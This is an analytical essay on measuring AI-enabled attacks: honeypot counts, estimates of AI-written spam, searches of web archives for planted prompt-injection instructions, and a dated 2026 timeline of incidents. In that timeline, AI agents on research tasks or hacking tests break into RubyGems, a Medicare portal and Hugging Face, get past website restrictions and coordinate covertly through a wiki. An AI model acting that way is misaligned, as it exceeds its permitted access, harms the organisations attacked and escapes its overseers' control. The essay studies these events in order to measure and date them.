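| FBI notice on ARTEX | Use since at least August 2026 | None |

hrbrmstr had run honeypots for some time but had recently reconfigured them to offer fake credentials. The change produced a more interesting result and also broke the series, since the earlier decoys gave thieves nothing comparable to steal.

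### The 800 percent rise

Amazon's most quoted figure is a rise of about 800 percent in attempts to exploit known flaws in AI software, from about 680,000 to 6.2 million between the first and third quarters of 2026.

An ordinary script can exploit a flaw in a model server just as it would in a web shop, without using AI or manipulating a model, so a count of attacks on model servers does not measure AI-enabled attacks. Amazon thinks the attackers mostly want cloud credentials and free computing power, which would attract thieves of any kind.

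The base period is also late. Companies had been running their own language models for years by early 2026, so the first quarter of that year is not a baseline for attacks on AI software in general. It could be a baseline for a model released that spring, but the figures could not show whether that model had caused the rise. Amazon could probably publish a longer series, since its review covered 12 months and included some data from 2024.

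Amazon may also have increased exposure by adding AI decoys between the two quarters. Neither Sugue nor Antipov reports how many there were in each. If the number had tripled, attempts per decoy would have risen only threefold.

The list of known flaws was also growing. Nearly half of the AI-targeted exploits in 2026 aimed at flaws that became public that year, and a flaw disclosed in June could not add to the first quarter's count. The vaccine researchers avoided this problem by fixing their list of illnesses in advance. For both quarters, Amazon could likewise count only attempts on flaws that were public by the end of 2025.

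A few busy attackers could also account for much of the total. Forty addresses, each as active as the busiest one in Palisade's record, would make more than 6 million attempts.

Amazon reported that attempts on all the other technologies MadPot tracks grew by about 80 percent over the same period, while attempts on AI software grew about ten times as much. If the whole network had expanded, both numbers should have risen at similar rates. The comparison does not rule out an expansion of the AI decoys alone.

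The waiting times are more convincing because they measure how soon a new decoy is attacked, which doesn't depend on how many other decoys there are. The median wait for an AI-targeted exploit fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026. If attempts arrive at random, they became about 11 times as frequent. Part of the increase could come from a longer list of recognised exploits or from decoys that imitate more popular software, but the shorter wait is still good evidence that each AI decoy attracted many more attacks in 2026 than in 2024.

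Attackers may partly be catching up with what they already do elsewhere. The fastest first contact with one of Amazon's AI decoys in 2026 took 87 seconds. In its earlier post, AWS had reported that attackers typically discovered a new MadPot sensor within about 90 seconds and tried to exploit it within about three minutes, so 107 minutes is slow by comparison. Criminals who already scan the whole internet may have added AI software to their targets.

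Raw interaction totals are a poor measure of attacker activity, as MadPot's history shows. SecurityWeek's *AWS Using MadPot Decoy System to Disrupt APTs, Botnets* reported more than 100 million interactions a day, compared with nearly 2 billion now. Amazon described the network as having "tens of thousands" of sensors both times, which could mean anything from 20,000 to 90,000. The increase could reflect more attacker activity, more sensors, or a change in how Amazon counts interactions.

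### Measuring sensitivity with known agents

Three confirmed agents in 16.6 million interactions could mean that agents were very rare or that the decoy missed most of them. Sending known agents at the decoy and counting how many it identifies would help distinguish these explanations. Reworr and Volkov did some of this testing before launch and found that their agents' response to planted text depended on its wording and the requested action, which suggests that no single number describes the decoy's sensitivity.

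*Honeyval* (Vero, Kaczmarczyck et al., 2026) is a more thorough test, built for a different purpose. It uses AI agents to attack decoy web services run by language models, and measures how often the agents identify the service as a decoy. The test covers 16 web applications, and each agent has a specific goal, such as changing an administrator's password.

The most useful part of the design is its controls. Each agent also attacks real versions of the same applications, one with a flaw and one without. The agent should succeed against the flawed version, which shows that it is a competent attacker, and give up on the secure version. Reporting either version as a decoy is a false positive. A separate control checks whether the decoy answers harmless requests as the real application would.

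In most cases, agents identified the model-run decoys well under 40 percent of the time. They identified simple decoys with fixed rules much more often, and sent them an average of 30.7 requests, compared with 78.5 for the model-run ones. Cowrie may have the same weakness because it also relies on prepared responses, although it imitates a command line rather than a web service. The agents had the option to report a decoy and leave, which may have made them more likely to label a system a decoy than a criminal's agent would be.

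Honeyval's design could also be used to measure how often decoys detect AI agents, though Honeyval does not measure this itself. Researchers would give a range of agents the same goal and run each against two decoys that are identical except that only one contains planted text. The decoy without planted text would show whether an agent is able and willing to attack at all. A commercial model that refuses, for example, would not count as a missed detection. Researchers would estimate the false-positive rate from how often scripts and human volunteers are flagged as agents.

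Palisade's decoy can confirm an agent only if the agent passes several steps. Suppose, using invented figures, that 70 percent of agents stay long enough to read the planted text, half of those act on it, and 60 percent of those respond quickly enough. The overall sensitivity is then 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 21 percent, so three confirmed agents would imply about 14 real ones. Measuring each rate separately would show which step misses the most agents. The timing test is a likely candidate, because Palisade set it using GPT-4o and newer models often spend longer reasoning before they act. Amazon's suspected agent averaged about eight seconds between actions.

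Testing a detector on a variety of agents matters more than running many tests. If a detector catches one agent in all 60 runs, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 5 percent on its miss rate for that agent, at 95 percent confidence. That bound doesn't apply to agents built on other models, and attackers may use modified or self-hosted models that researchers haven't tested.

Palisade's decoy also becomes less sensitive over time, because developers train new models to resist indirect prompt injection, which criminals use to hijack people's AI assistants. The decoy's planted text is a harmless form of the same technique.

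A steady count could therefore hide a steep rise. Suppose a decoy detects 60 percent of agents in its first year and 10 percent in its third, and detects six agents in each of those years. The number of agents would have risen from about 10 to about 60, but an analyst who assumed constant sensitivity would report no change.

Operators can correct for this by repeating the test whenever a major new model comes out and publishing the result with the count. They should also run any improved decoy alongside the original and store full sessions, including those that no test flagged. An agent that ignored the planted text in 2026 will still have left its commands and their timing in the log, which researchers can check later against better signatures.

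## Emails and web pages from before and after a model's release

Palisade's decoy went online too late to record a period before capable AI agents existed. Email security companies, however, were already collecting malicious messages when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) uses one of these collections to produce what is probably the clearest baseline so far for an AI-enabled attack.

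### Malicious emails before and after ChatGPT

Researchers from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the email security company Barracuda analysed hundreds of thousands of spam and fraud emails that Barracuda had detected between February 2022 and April 2025. People almost certainly wrote the emails from the first ten months, before ChatGPT's release, so these serve the same purpose as the 2015 emails in the earlier example.

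The team ran three AI-text detectors on the whole collection. They used the early emails to measure how often each detector wrongly flagged human writing. To measure how much AI writing the detectors caught, they generated a varied set of emails with language models and ran the detectors on those.

All three detectors showed a steady rise in AI-written email after ChatGPT's release. Using the most precise detector, the researchers estimated that models had written at least 51 percent of the spam by April 2025. For business email compromise, in which a fraudster typically asks a senior employee for a payment, the estimate was 14 percent. The researchers describe both figures as conservative.

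Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) attributes the lower figure for business email compromise to the precision these attacks require. Detectors may also miss more AI writing in these emails than in spam, because a fraudster's opening message is often only a sentence or two, which gives them little text to analyze.

The collection includes only emails that Barracuda caught. Barracuda thinks polished language helps AI-written emails get past filters. If so, they make up a larger share of all malicious emails than estimated. The estimates also count emails rather than senders. The researchers found signs that attackers use models to produce many versions of the same message, so a few busy spammers who switched to AI could account for much of the 51 percent.

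The figure is also becoming outdated. Barracuda (2026) still referred readers to it in a February 2026 article in *MIT Technology Review*, although developers had released many new models since April 2025.

### Correcting for the detector's errors

The share of emails that a detector flags is not the share that AI wrote, because the detector misses some AI emails and wrongly flags some human ones. If AI wrote a share a of the emails, the detector flags

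flagged share = a × sensitivity + (1 − a) × false-positive rate

Solving for a gives the correction:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Suppose a detector with a false-positive rate of 1 percent and a sensitivity of 60 percent flags 30 percent of this year's emails. The true share of AI-written emails is then (0.30 − 0.01)/(0.60 − 0.01), or about 49 percent. If AI wrote 492 of 1,000 emails, for example, the detector would catch about 295 of them and wrongly flag about 5 of the other 508, for a total of 300.

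Changing the detector's error rates shows which one matters more:

| Flagged share | False-positive rate | Sensitivity | True share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1% | 60% | 49% |
| 30% | 5% | 60% | 45% |
| 30% | 1% | 40% | 74% |
| 3% | 1% | 60% | 3.4% |
| 3% | 1% | 40% | 5.1% |
| 3% | 3% | 60% | 0% |

When AI writing is rare, the detector's false-positive rate matters most, as it did for Axelsson's intrusion detectors, and researchers can measure it by running the detector on old emails. Sensitivity, the share of AI-written emails that the detector catches, matters far more once AI writing is common, but measuring it requires AI-written samples, which old emails do not contain. The emails from 2022 are therefore better evidence of when AI-written spam began to spread than of whether it had reached 40 or 60 percent by 2025.

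An analyst who doesn't know the sensitivity can assume it is 100 percent, which gives the lowest possible share. In the first example, that would be 0.29/0.99, or 29 percent. If the same detector flagged 65 percent of emails, the formula would give a true share of 108 percent, which is impossible and would mean that one of the measured error rates no longer applies.

### What can make the correction wrong

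The formula assumes that people still write as they did in 2022, which may be false. The AI-style labels on Android malware started rising in 2017, when no model could have written it, and ten months of early emails are too few to reveal such a slow trend. Language models may also be changing how people write. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) cites evidence that people have begun to use typical AI words in speech, and that some writers now avoid those words. It is unclear which effect is stronger. A fraudster might also copy someone else's AI-written email, which a detector would flag even though the fraudster never used a model.

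Sensitivity can change too, because each new model writes differently and attackers may use models or prompts that the researchers didn't test. For example, Geng and Trotta estimated AI use in computer science abstracts from early 2024 at 35 percent, while Liang and colleagues put it at 18 percent. Both teams had prompted popular models to learn how AI writes, and Holzwarth and colleagues attribute the difference to the choice of models and prompts. If spammers have moved to models that sound more human, the 2025 estimate is too low. As with honeypots, researchers can correct for this by retesting the detector whenever a major new model comes out.

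Criminals could also have used AI before ChatGPT, because OpenAI had offered developers access to an earlier model, GPT-3, since 2020. If a detector flagged AI-written emails from 2022, the researchers would have counted those correct flags as errors, making the false-positive rate too high and the estimate for 2025 slightly too low. The early emails are therefore a good baseline for ChatGPT and later systems, but a less certain one for AI writing in general.

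A detector may flag an email as "AI-generated" when a person wrote it and a chatbot only corrected it. This seems to be common. In Wang (2025), *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*, Hao says that attackers mainly use AI to improve the quality of their emails, not to change their strategy. The flagged emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors than the others, but conveyed about the same urgency.

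However, that comparison is somewhat circular. If the detectors treat good grammar as a sign of AI, the emails they flag will have good grammar whoever wrote them. Comparing all the emails from 2025 with all those from 2022 would avoid this problem and show whether malicious email as a whole had become more polished.

AI can also help with parts of an email that a text detector doesn't examine, and an estimate based on the wording of emails would miss this help. The email security company Sublime Security describes a phishing campaign that Microsoft detected in August 2025, in which a model had apparently written the code hidden in an image file. Microsoft's evidence included the code's long descriptive function names and needlessly elaborate structure.

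### Excess words in scientific papers

Researchers can also measure AI writing without a trained detector. *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez et al., 2024) applies a method from studies of excess mortality to the words in biomedical abstracts. Those studies estimate a pandemic's death toll by comparing actual deaths with the number expected from earlier years. For each word, Kobak and colleagues calculated the share of abstracts containing it each year, projected the trend from 2021 and 2022 to 2024, and compared the projection with the actual share.

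The word "delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. The share of abstracts containing the much more common word "potential" was 4.5 percentage points higher than expected. If AI explains that excess, models must have helped with at least 4.5 percent of abstracts. A group of 222 rarer words raised this minimum to 11 percent, and a separate group of ten common words gave almost the same figure. The published version, *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025), put the minimum for 2024 at 13.5 percent.

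The researchers also repeated the calculation for each year from 2013, to see how much vocabulary changes without AI. From 2013 to 2019, no word exceeded its expected share by more than one percentage point. The covid-19 pandemic brought a much larger change, with 189 excess words in 2021, but nearly all described subject matter, such as "respiratory" and "remdesivir". The first half of 2024 had 382 excess words, almost all reflecting writing style. This longer baseline is an advantage over the email study, which had only ten months of data from before ChatGPT.

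Holzwarth and colleagues extended the method with the same equation used to correct for detector errors. A marker word acts as the detector. Its false-positive rate is the share of human-written papers that contain it, and its sensitivity is the share of AI-assisted papers that do. The false-positive rate can be projected from papers published between 2018 and 2022. The sensitivity is unknown, so the researchers set it to 100 percent to get a minimum estimate of the share of papers that are AI-assisted.

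For example, half of all abstracts in December 2025 contained the word "these", while the earlier trend predicted a third. The minimum share of AI-assisted abstracts is then (0.50 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33), or 25 percent. The researchers also counted papers that contained at least one word from a larger set. With enough words, nearly every AI-assisted paper contains one, so the assumption of 100 percent sensitivity is almost true and the minimum is close to the real share. In simulations, the estimate was within two percentage points of the real share.

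By this method, 89 percent of full papers and 68 percent of abstracts showed signs of AI help in December 2025. The figure for full papers is higher partly because authors have more opportunities to use a model in a long text. In samples of 255 words, the share was 68 percent for discussion sections and 32 percent for methods sections. Similarly, an estimate for spam would probably be higher if it counted whole campaigns instead of single emails, because a single use of AI would be enough for a campaign to count.

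The drawback of using so many marker words is that most human-written papers also contain at least one. In an analysis with 251 marker words, the share of papers containing at least one rose from 83 percent in 2022 to 95 percent in 2025, and Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that 68 percent of papers had AI help. If human writers had picked up enough of these words that 88 percent of their own papers contained at least one, the estimate would fall to 58 percent. The researchers acknowledge that their projection becomes less reliable the further it extends beyond 2022. They find some reassurance in surveys, including one by the publisher Wiley in which more than 70 percent of respondents in mid-2025 reported using AI to help them write.

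Old papers are also useful for testing ready-made detectors. When Holzwarth and colleagues compiled earlier estimates, they left out results from the Sapling detector because its estimates of AI use were high for papers from before 2022.

The method could work on malicious email, but it would be harder. One large spam campaign can suddenly make a word common, so analysts would have to track style words and count each campaign once. Emails are also much shorter than papers, so they contain fewer marker words. Careful writers can also remove these words, which Kobak and colleagues suggest is one reason their estimates were lower for Britain and Australia than for China and South Korea.

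### Counting all phishing emails

In October 2023 the security company SlashNext (2023) reported that malicious phishing emails had increased by 1,265 percent since the fourth quarter of 2022. Its chief executive, Patrick Harr, said it was "not a coincidence" that ChatGPT appeared in the same period.

SlashNext counted all phishing emails, whether or not AI had written them. Its baseline was a single quarter, which cannot show whether phishing was already increasing, and ChatGPT was available for the last month of that quarter. Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on SlashNext's 2023 report on phishing* (2023) points out that SlashNext reported an average of 31,000 attacks a day without disclosing how many emails it had examined. New customers or better detection could therefore explain part of the rise.

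The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association, found nothing close to a 14-fold increase over the same period. Its *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2022* counted 1,350,037 attacks, and its *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 3rd Quarter 2023* counted 999,956, a fall of 26 percent. Its *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2023* gives a lower figure of 888,585 for the end of 2022, which would make the change a 13 percent rise. The monthly counts in the fourth-quarter report add up to the higher figure.

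These numbers don't directly contradict SlashNext's, because APWG counts phishing websites and one site can serve any number of emails. SlashNext also classed 68 percent of its phishing emails as business email compromise, which often needs no website. But APWG's record shows how much phishing can change for reasons unrelated to AI. APWG attributes part of the fall in 2023 to the closure of Freenom, a service that had given away domain names and that phishers had used for years.

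SlashNext counted all phishing, which shows whether people are receiving more of it, while Hao and colleagues measured the share written with AI, which shows how attackers write it. If every spammer switched to AI but sent the same number of emails, the AI share would reach 100 percent and the volume would stay the same. If a cheap new mailing service doubled the volume, the AI share might not change.

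The email study can still help test SlashNext's explanation. A 1,265 percent increase means 13.65 emails for every one before. If people were still writing as many as before and AI wrote all the extra ones, AI would have written 12.65 of every 13.65, or 93 percent. Hao and colleagues found much lower shares a year and a half later, including only 14 percent for business email compromise. Their emails came from a different company and their figures are minimums, but the gap is very large. AI may have helped phishers in ways other than writing, but AI writing seems unlikely to explain most of the increase SlashNext reported.

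Measuring both the volume of malicious email and the share written by AI would be more informative than measuring either alone. Suppose 10,000 mailboxes received 1,000 malicious emails a month before ChatGPT and 1,500 afterwards, and that AI wrote 51 percent of the later ones. AI would then account for 765 emails, and the number written by people would have fallen from 1,000 to 735. About a third of the AI emails would have replaced human ones, and the rest would be additional. This comparison requires a stable set of mailboxes. To learn whether the extra emails did any harm, analysts would also need fraud statistics, which are incomplete too.

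### Instructions planted on web pages

Researchers can look for indirect prompt injection in archives of the web. Common Crawl publishes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages, mostly from static sites such as blogs and forums. *AI threats in the wild* (2026) describes how Google researchers searched several snapshots for instructions aimed at AI systems. They first searched for phrases such as "if you are an AI". Gemini then classified each match as part of the page's ordinary content or suspiciously out of place, and people reviewed the results.

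Most of the initial matches were harmless security articles, research papers and tutorials that quoted the same phrases to explain the attack. Many of the real instructions were pranks, such as telling an AI assistant to change its tone. Others promoted a business, asked AI systems to stay away, or sent them to a page that never finishes loading. A few tried to steal data or delete the user's files, but these looked like individual experiments. Google saw little sign of the advanced techniques that security researchers had published in 2025.

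Google also found that the malicious category grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. The rise is hard to assess because Google gives no counts. If the number went from 25 to 33, chance alone would produce a rise at least that large about 18 percent of the time. If it went from 250 to 330, chance would do so less than 1 time in 1,000. Google doesn't mention adjusting for the size of the snapshots either, and going from 2 to 3 billion pages could by itself increase a count by half.

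*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* reports a search of about half of the October 2025 web archive snapshot, or 1.2 billion addresses, for 3,963 phrases. The search found 27,860 matches. A check of every match, by hand or in groups of near-identical cases, confirmed 12,075 as real instructions to AI systems, so more than half were false positives. The often-quoted total of 15,300 includes about 3,300 cases from targeted searches for such phrases on two search engines for internet-connected devices. The web archive alone gives a rate of about 10 per million addresses, compared with the 13 per million that the total implies.

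Even these 12,075 cases are far from independent, because they came from only 285 of the nearly 25 million sites that the researchers searched. In the combined data, 54 templates accounted for 95 percent of cases, and one of them, a request for a story, appeared on 1,463 pages at two sites. A single site owner can therefore change the total considerably by adding or removing a line of code. Counting sites instead of pages would make a trend more reliable, except on job boards and similar platforms, where many people post on one site.

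The rate also depends on which instructions count as attacks. Their purpose was to protect personal information or copyrighted text in about 4,100 cases, and to identify AI visitors in about 3,100 (some cases had more than one purpose). It was to extract confidential data in only 13 cases, on ten sites, so a baseline for data theft would start from far fewer cases than the headline figure.

Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes more serious attempts that the security company Forcepoint found. One page contained complete instructions for a PayPal payment, aimed at AI agents that can spend money. Forcepoint was hunting for examples, so its findings show that such attempts exist but not how common they are. It saw the same templates on several sites and took this as a sign of organised tooling. That may be right for the payment schemes, but repeated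 wording is generally weak evidence of organisation, because people also copy jokes and warnings from each other.

Few of the planted instructions seem to work. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* tested 100 of them by asking 13 models to summarise the pages, each presented in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 trials, or 1.6 percent. Small models reading plain text followed it most often, in 8 percent of trials. Models followed it less often when they could see the page's code, partly because the code can reveal that the text is hidden, but also because long pages sometimes exceeded what a model could read. The test covered only summaries, so it doesn't show how often an agent with access to email or payments would act on such an instruction. Counting planted instructions can help date the first attempted attacks, but it can't show when one first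 succeeded.

### Building the baseline afterwards

Researchers can still measure an earlier rate using Common Crawl's older snapshots. The stored copies don't change when a site owner edits a page, and they include the page's code and the server's headers as well as the visible text. The code and headers are essential because about 87 percent of the instructions in the 2025 search were invisible to human readers. Researchers could search a snapshot from each year since 2019 for the same 3,963 phrases. The earliest snapshots would provide the false-positive rate, and later ones might contain the first trace of a real attempt.

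Nobody appears to have published such a search. Neither Google nor *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* reports results from a Common Crawl snapshot earlier than October 2025. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* does cite a 2024 article by Tushkanov on real-world injections, so the practice is at least that old.

The closest thing to an earlier measurement comes from the Internet Archive, which keeps dated copies of individual pages. The researchers looked up the pages on which they had found instructions in October 2025. Of the 8,620 pages with a copy from a year earlier, 5,672 (66 percent) already contained the instructions. People had therefore planted instructions on thousands of pages by October 2024.

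The researchers looked up only pages that still had instructions in October 2025, so they could not find any that had lost them before then. Their result therefore does not establish that the number of pages with instructions grew by half over the year. If a third of these pages disappeared each year and the same number of new ones replaced them, the lookup would give the same result with no growth. Measuring growth requires a new search of the 2024 snapshot.

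The false-positive rate from old snapshots would also need adjusting. Hardly anyone was writing about prompt injection before 2022, so a 2019 snapshot would contain none of the security articles that now produce most of the false matches. An analyst who subtracted the 2019 rate from the 2026 rate would count those articles as attacks. Researchers would therefore still have to review the recent matches, and they could count the articles separately to see how quickly their number is growing.

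Even a complete search of Common Crawl would miss much of what AI systems read. Common Crawl skips pages that require a login and sites that ask crawlers to stay away, which excludes most major social media. Site owners who block crawlers may also be the most likely to plant instructions against AI, so the archive probably undercounts defensive cases. If more sites have blocked crawlers in recent years, that undercount has grown. An attacker can also show the instructions only to AI agents and give every other visitor, including the crawler, a clean page. A phrase search would also miss text inside images and most instructions in languages other than English.

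Private email may be the most serious omission, because an attacker who wants a company's data has more reason to email the company's AI assistant than to plant text on a public website. Email security companies could fill part of this gap. If Barracuda still has the full code of the messages it collected in 2022, including text that recipients could not see, it could search them for planted instructions and compare the results with those from this year's mail.

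## Public logs and the dating of AI agents' first hacking attempts

Common Crawl and Barracuda's archive preserve text that people and models wrote, while some public web services keep dated logs of what visitors asked them to do. In 2026, outside researchers used such logs to trace AI agents that had attacked systems nobody had told them to attack. Between July and September, the date of the earliest known attack of this kind moved about two months earlier, and the date of the earliest known activity that researchers connect with such agents moved about four months earlier.

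### The order of discovery

The first case to become public was the July break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during a test in which OpenAI had asked its agents to hack something else. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that the company did not intend to release. Analysts therefore had no release date to use as even a rough earliest date for the attacks.

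Researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then went to OpenAI's offices to examine the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were involved between 7 and 13 July, the dates OpenAI had chosen as the scope of the incident. According to the opening of METR's report, which beSpacific (2026) reproduced, three investigators spent a total of six days on site, mostly studying that week. They learned a good deal about the week, but with that scope they were unlikely to find out when such behaviour had started.

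*Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues, 2026), published on 4 September, described about 18,000 posts by agents, most of them on DseWiki, a nearly disused German-language wiki. The agents had ordinary web research tasks and were using the wiki to share answers. They first tried to edit a public wiki on 11 May and first succeeded on DseWiki on 24 May. The researchers could date the posts because DseWiki keeps every edit of more than 64 characters. Within days, volunteers found traces on other sites. Von Arx's group counted 23 more sites, and she told reporters, "We have no idea how much is out there," in an article carried by Euronext. One of the researchers told Fortune (2026) that the new finds pointed to activity before and after the period they had first described.

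A week later, agents attacked RubyGems, the public library of software packages for the Ruby programming language. *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026) dates the agents' first package to 5 May and more than 2,000 others to 11 and 12 May. The agents tried to steal users' access keys through a flaw that was unknown at the time, and the researchers don't know whether the attempt succeeded. The agents also got their own code to run on RubyDoc.info, a site that builds documentation for Ruby packages.

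RubyGems had noticed this attack while it was happening. It suspended new sign-ups on 12 May and removed more than 500 packages the next day. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026) reports that security companies studied the packages too, but nobody could see why an attacker would want the public data the agents were collecting from British councils. On 7 July, a public malware database entry, OSV's *MAL-2026-8187* (2026), listed one of the packages, "oaifetchgemugkejy". Hundreds of the packages had "oai", an obvious abbreviation of OpenAI, in their names, but 122 days passed between the public alarm and the report that identified the attackers as OpenAI's agents.

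*Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), published on 23 September by Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, reported agent activity from March and three hacking attempts from May and June. It moved the date of the first known hacking attempt further than any other study. On the day it was published, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government portal holding statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reported failed attempts on two more governments.

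### The order of events

| Date in 2026 | Event | Public as agents' work |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March | Elaborate attempt to fetch Thai government statistics through urlquery.net | 23 September |
| 5 May | First package on RubyGems | 11 September |
| 11–12 May | Main attack on RubyGems; code runs on RubyDoc.info | 11 September |
| 24 May | First successful post on DseWiki | 4 September |
| 25–26 May | Hacking attempt on the University of New Mexico's digital library | 23 September |
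| 26 May | Agents exploit a flaw in OpenAI's own package server | By 26 August |
| 28 May | Attempts on Data USA, a public statistics site, and on Canada's national archives | 23 and 30 September |
| 17 June | Attempt on the US Department of Education | By 30 September |
| 19 June (Australian time) | Break-in at the Medicare portal | 24 September (Australian time) |
| 20–21 June | Attempt on the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare appears in urlquery.net's records | 23 September |
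| 9–13 July | Break-in at Hugging Face | July |

The incidents involving Hugging Face, the wikis, RubyGems and urlquery.net became public in the reverse of the order in which they began, partly because each discovery gave researchers new patterns to look for. Kitts and colleagues, for example, recognised the wiki agents' retrieval methods in the RubyGems packages and found that the June packages targeted 49 of the same files. Earlier discoveries also attract more attention than later ones.

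Incident databases would have been a poor guide to these events. The OECD's AI incident monitor has two entries on the wiki case, both with AI-written summaries. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates it to spring 2024, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates it to May 2023. An analyst who relied on the second entry would put the onset three years too early, and one who counted both entries would count the same event twice.

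### Why March is firmer than November

urlquery.net is a security service. A user submits a suspicious web address, and the service opens the page and publishes a report on what it found, unless the user has asked for a private scan. Nothing in such a report states that an AI agent made the request, so Cable and colleagues had to infer it from the pattern. They identified about 30,000 scans between November 2025 and September 2026 that may have come from agents.

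On 6 March a person or an AI agent used the service to look for Thai drug-enforcement statistics. The first request was direct. When it failed, the next went through another web service, and the last used a small program written for the purpose. This looks like an agent adapting as it goes, though a determined programmer might do the same. The logs from mid-April make an agent much more likely, because they show the same unusual technique in thousands of requests. Many of these targeted the same data sources as the wiki agents' requests, and their number collapsed on the same day as the wiki activity.

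The link from 6 March to OpenAI is therefore indirect. It depends on a technique that reappeared about six weeks later, and another developer's agent could have come up with it too.

The November evidence lacks even that link. It consists of bursts of simpler requests for historical theme park statistics and Thai government data. Agents used the same sources in 2026, but students, journalists and ordinary scripts also retrieve government statistics. Cable and colleagues call this evidence weaker and are less confident that the same agents were involved.

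They suggest that the agents may have learned their methods over one or more training runs, since the requests became more inventive between November and May, but say the evidence doesn't prove this. Part of the apparent progression could come from how the requests were found. Elaborate requests are easier to recognise as an agent's work than simple ones, so any sophisticated agents in November would have been noticed, while simple requests by agents in earlier months might have been mistaken for other people's.

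### Attributing the requests to OpenAI

Cable and colleagues link two of the three hacking attempts, on Data USA and the Australian institute, to the wiki agents, which OpenAI has confirmed were its own. They base this on shared targets, tactics and timing. They do not directly link the attempt on the University of New Mexico to those agents.

Shared targets are the weakest of these clues. The requests to the US Department of Education matched a question in DeepSearchQA, a set of web research tasks from Google that any developer can use, so two agents looking for the same obscure figure may just be working on the same benchmark. Different companies' models also use similar tactics. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists later reports by volunteers in which models from MiniMax and other developers tried to get past website restrictions during benchmark runs, and others in which the model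 and its operator are unknown.

The timing is more persuasive. Internet addresses associated with OpenAI first visited the wiki on 21 June, and the agents' posts stopped abruptly the next day. Another company's agents would have had no reason to stop using urlquery.net at the same time.

More than 10,000 of the requests to the Department of Education also carried a tag beginning with "oai". A copycat is unlikely to have sent them, because the department received them in June, nearly three months before the wiki report made the pattern widely known. It is still possible, since anyone can add such a tag, and the thief in hrbrmstr's honeypot records used hundreds of false names. It is less certain who sent the 899 Canadian requests, 13 of which carried attacks. Cable and colleagues do not confidently attribute them to OpenAI.

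### What a baseline would have added

People had edited DseWiki about 20 times in the previous decade, or about once every six months. The agents edited it on 26 days out of 30. Against that baseline, the change was obvious without a statistical test, but the baseline did not show what was writing the pages. By 19 June the administrator was deleting them.

urlquery.net is much busier, so the case for November depends on how often people and scripts made similar requests before capable agents existed. Suppose, as an invented example, that its records for 2021 contained six bursts of requests for obscure public statistics, or one every two months. A month with two or more bursts would then occur by chance about 9 percent of the time. An analyst who worked back through twelve months looking for the earliest suspicious one would have a 68 percent chance of finding such a month even if no agent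 had ever used the service.

Even if the 2021 records showed no bursts, the true rate could still be as high as one every four months by the rule of three. At that rate, the same search would find a suspicious month 28 percent of the time. The analyst would need several years of old records, or a stricter definition of a burst that was fixed before the search.

A baseline should strengthen the case for the March date if the signature is narrow enough. Security services receive many strange addresses, including malicious ones with code in them, and human testers may use these services to probe a site for flaws. Searching the old records for any address containing a program would therefore probably produce a long list, but far fewer addresses are likely to combine a program with a request for public statistics. If none of the scans from 2021 did, the request of 6 March would be hard to explain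 as ordinary use.

Cable and colleagues also searched a second log, from Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that fetches pages on request. The earliest hacking attempt they found there dates from 28 May, within three days of the earliest one in urlquery.net. This agreement suggests that attempts through such services began, or at least became more common, in late May. However, the researchers already knew the agents' habits when they searched, so they could have missed agents with different habits in both logs. The RubyGems agents, which used another route, were attacking two weeks earlier.

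### Activity, attempts and successes

The three hacking attempts in the urlquery.net study all date from late May and June. The March request was a workaround to get data. The study's title mentions "early rogue AI agent activity" and "attempts to hack" together, so a hurried reader could wrongly conclude that agents had been hacking since March.

The earliest known hacking attempt in the sequence was on RubyGems, on about 11 May. The date of the earliest success depends on what counts as a break-in. In May, the agents ran their own code on RubyDoc.info by using the site's practice of running scripts that package authors supply, which The Hacker News calls a design quirk. If that counts, the first success came in the same two days as the main attack. The first confirmed unauthorised access to non-public data on an outside organisation's system was on 19 June, when an agent got into the Medicare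 portal and obtained what Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, describes as both public and non-public files.

The task an agent was given matters as much as the date of its hacking attempt. The Hugging Face agents were taking a hacking test. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) reviews three Anthropic cases in which models also taking a hacking test reached real organisations' systems from an exercise described to them as an offline simulation. The agents on RubyGems and at the Medicare portal appear to have had ordinary research tasks. An analyst who wants to date hacking by agents with no hacking task would have to exclude the Hugging Face and Anthropic cases.

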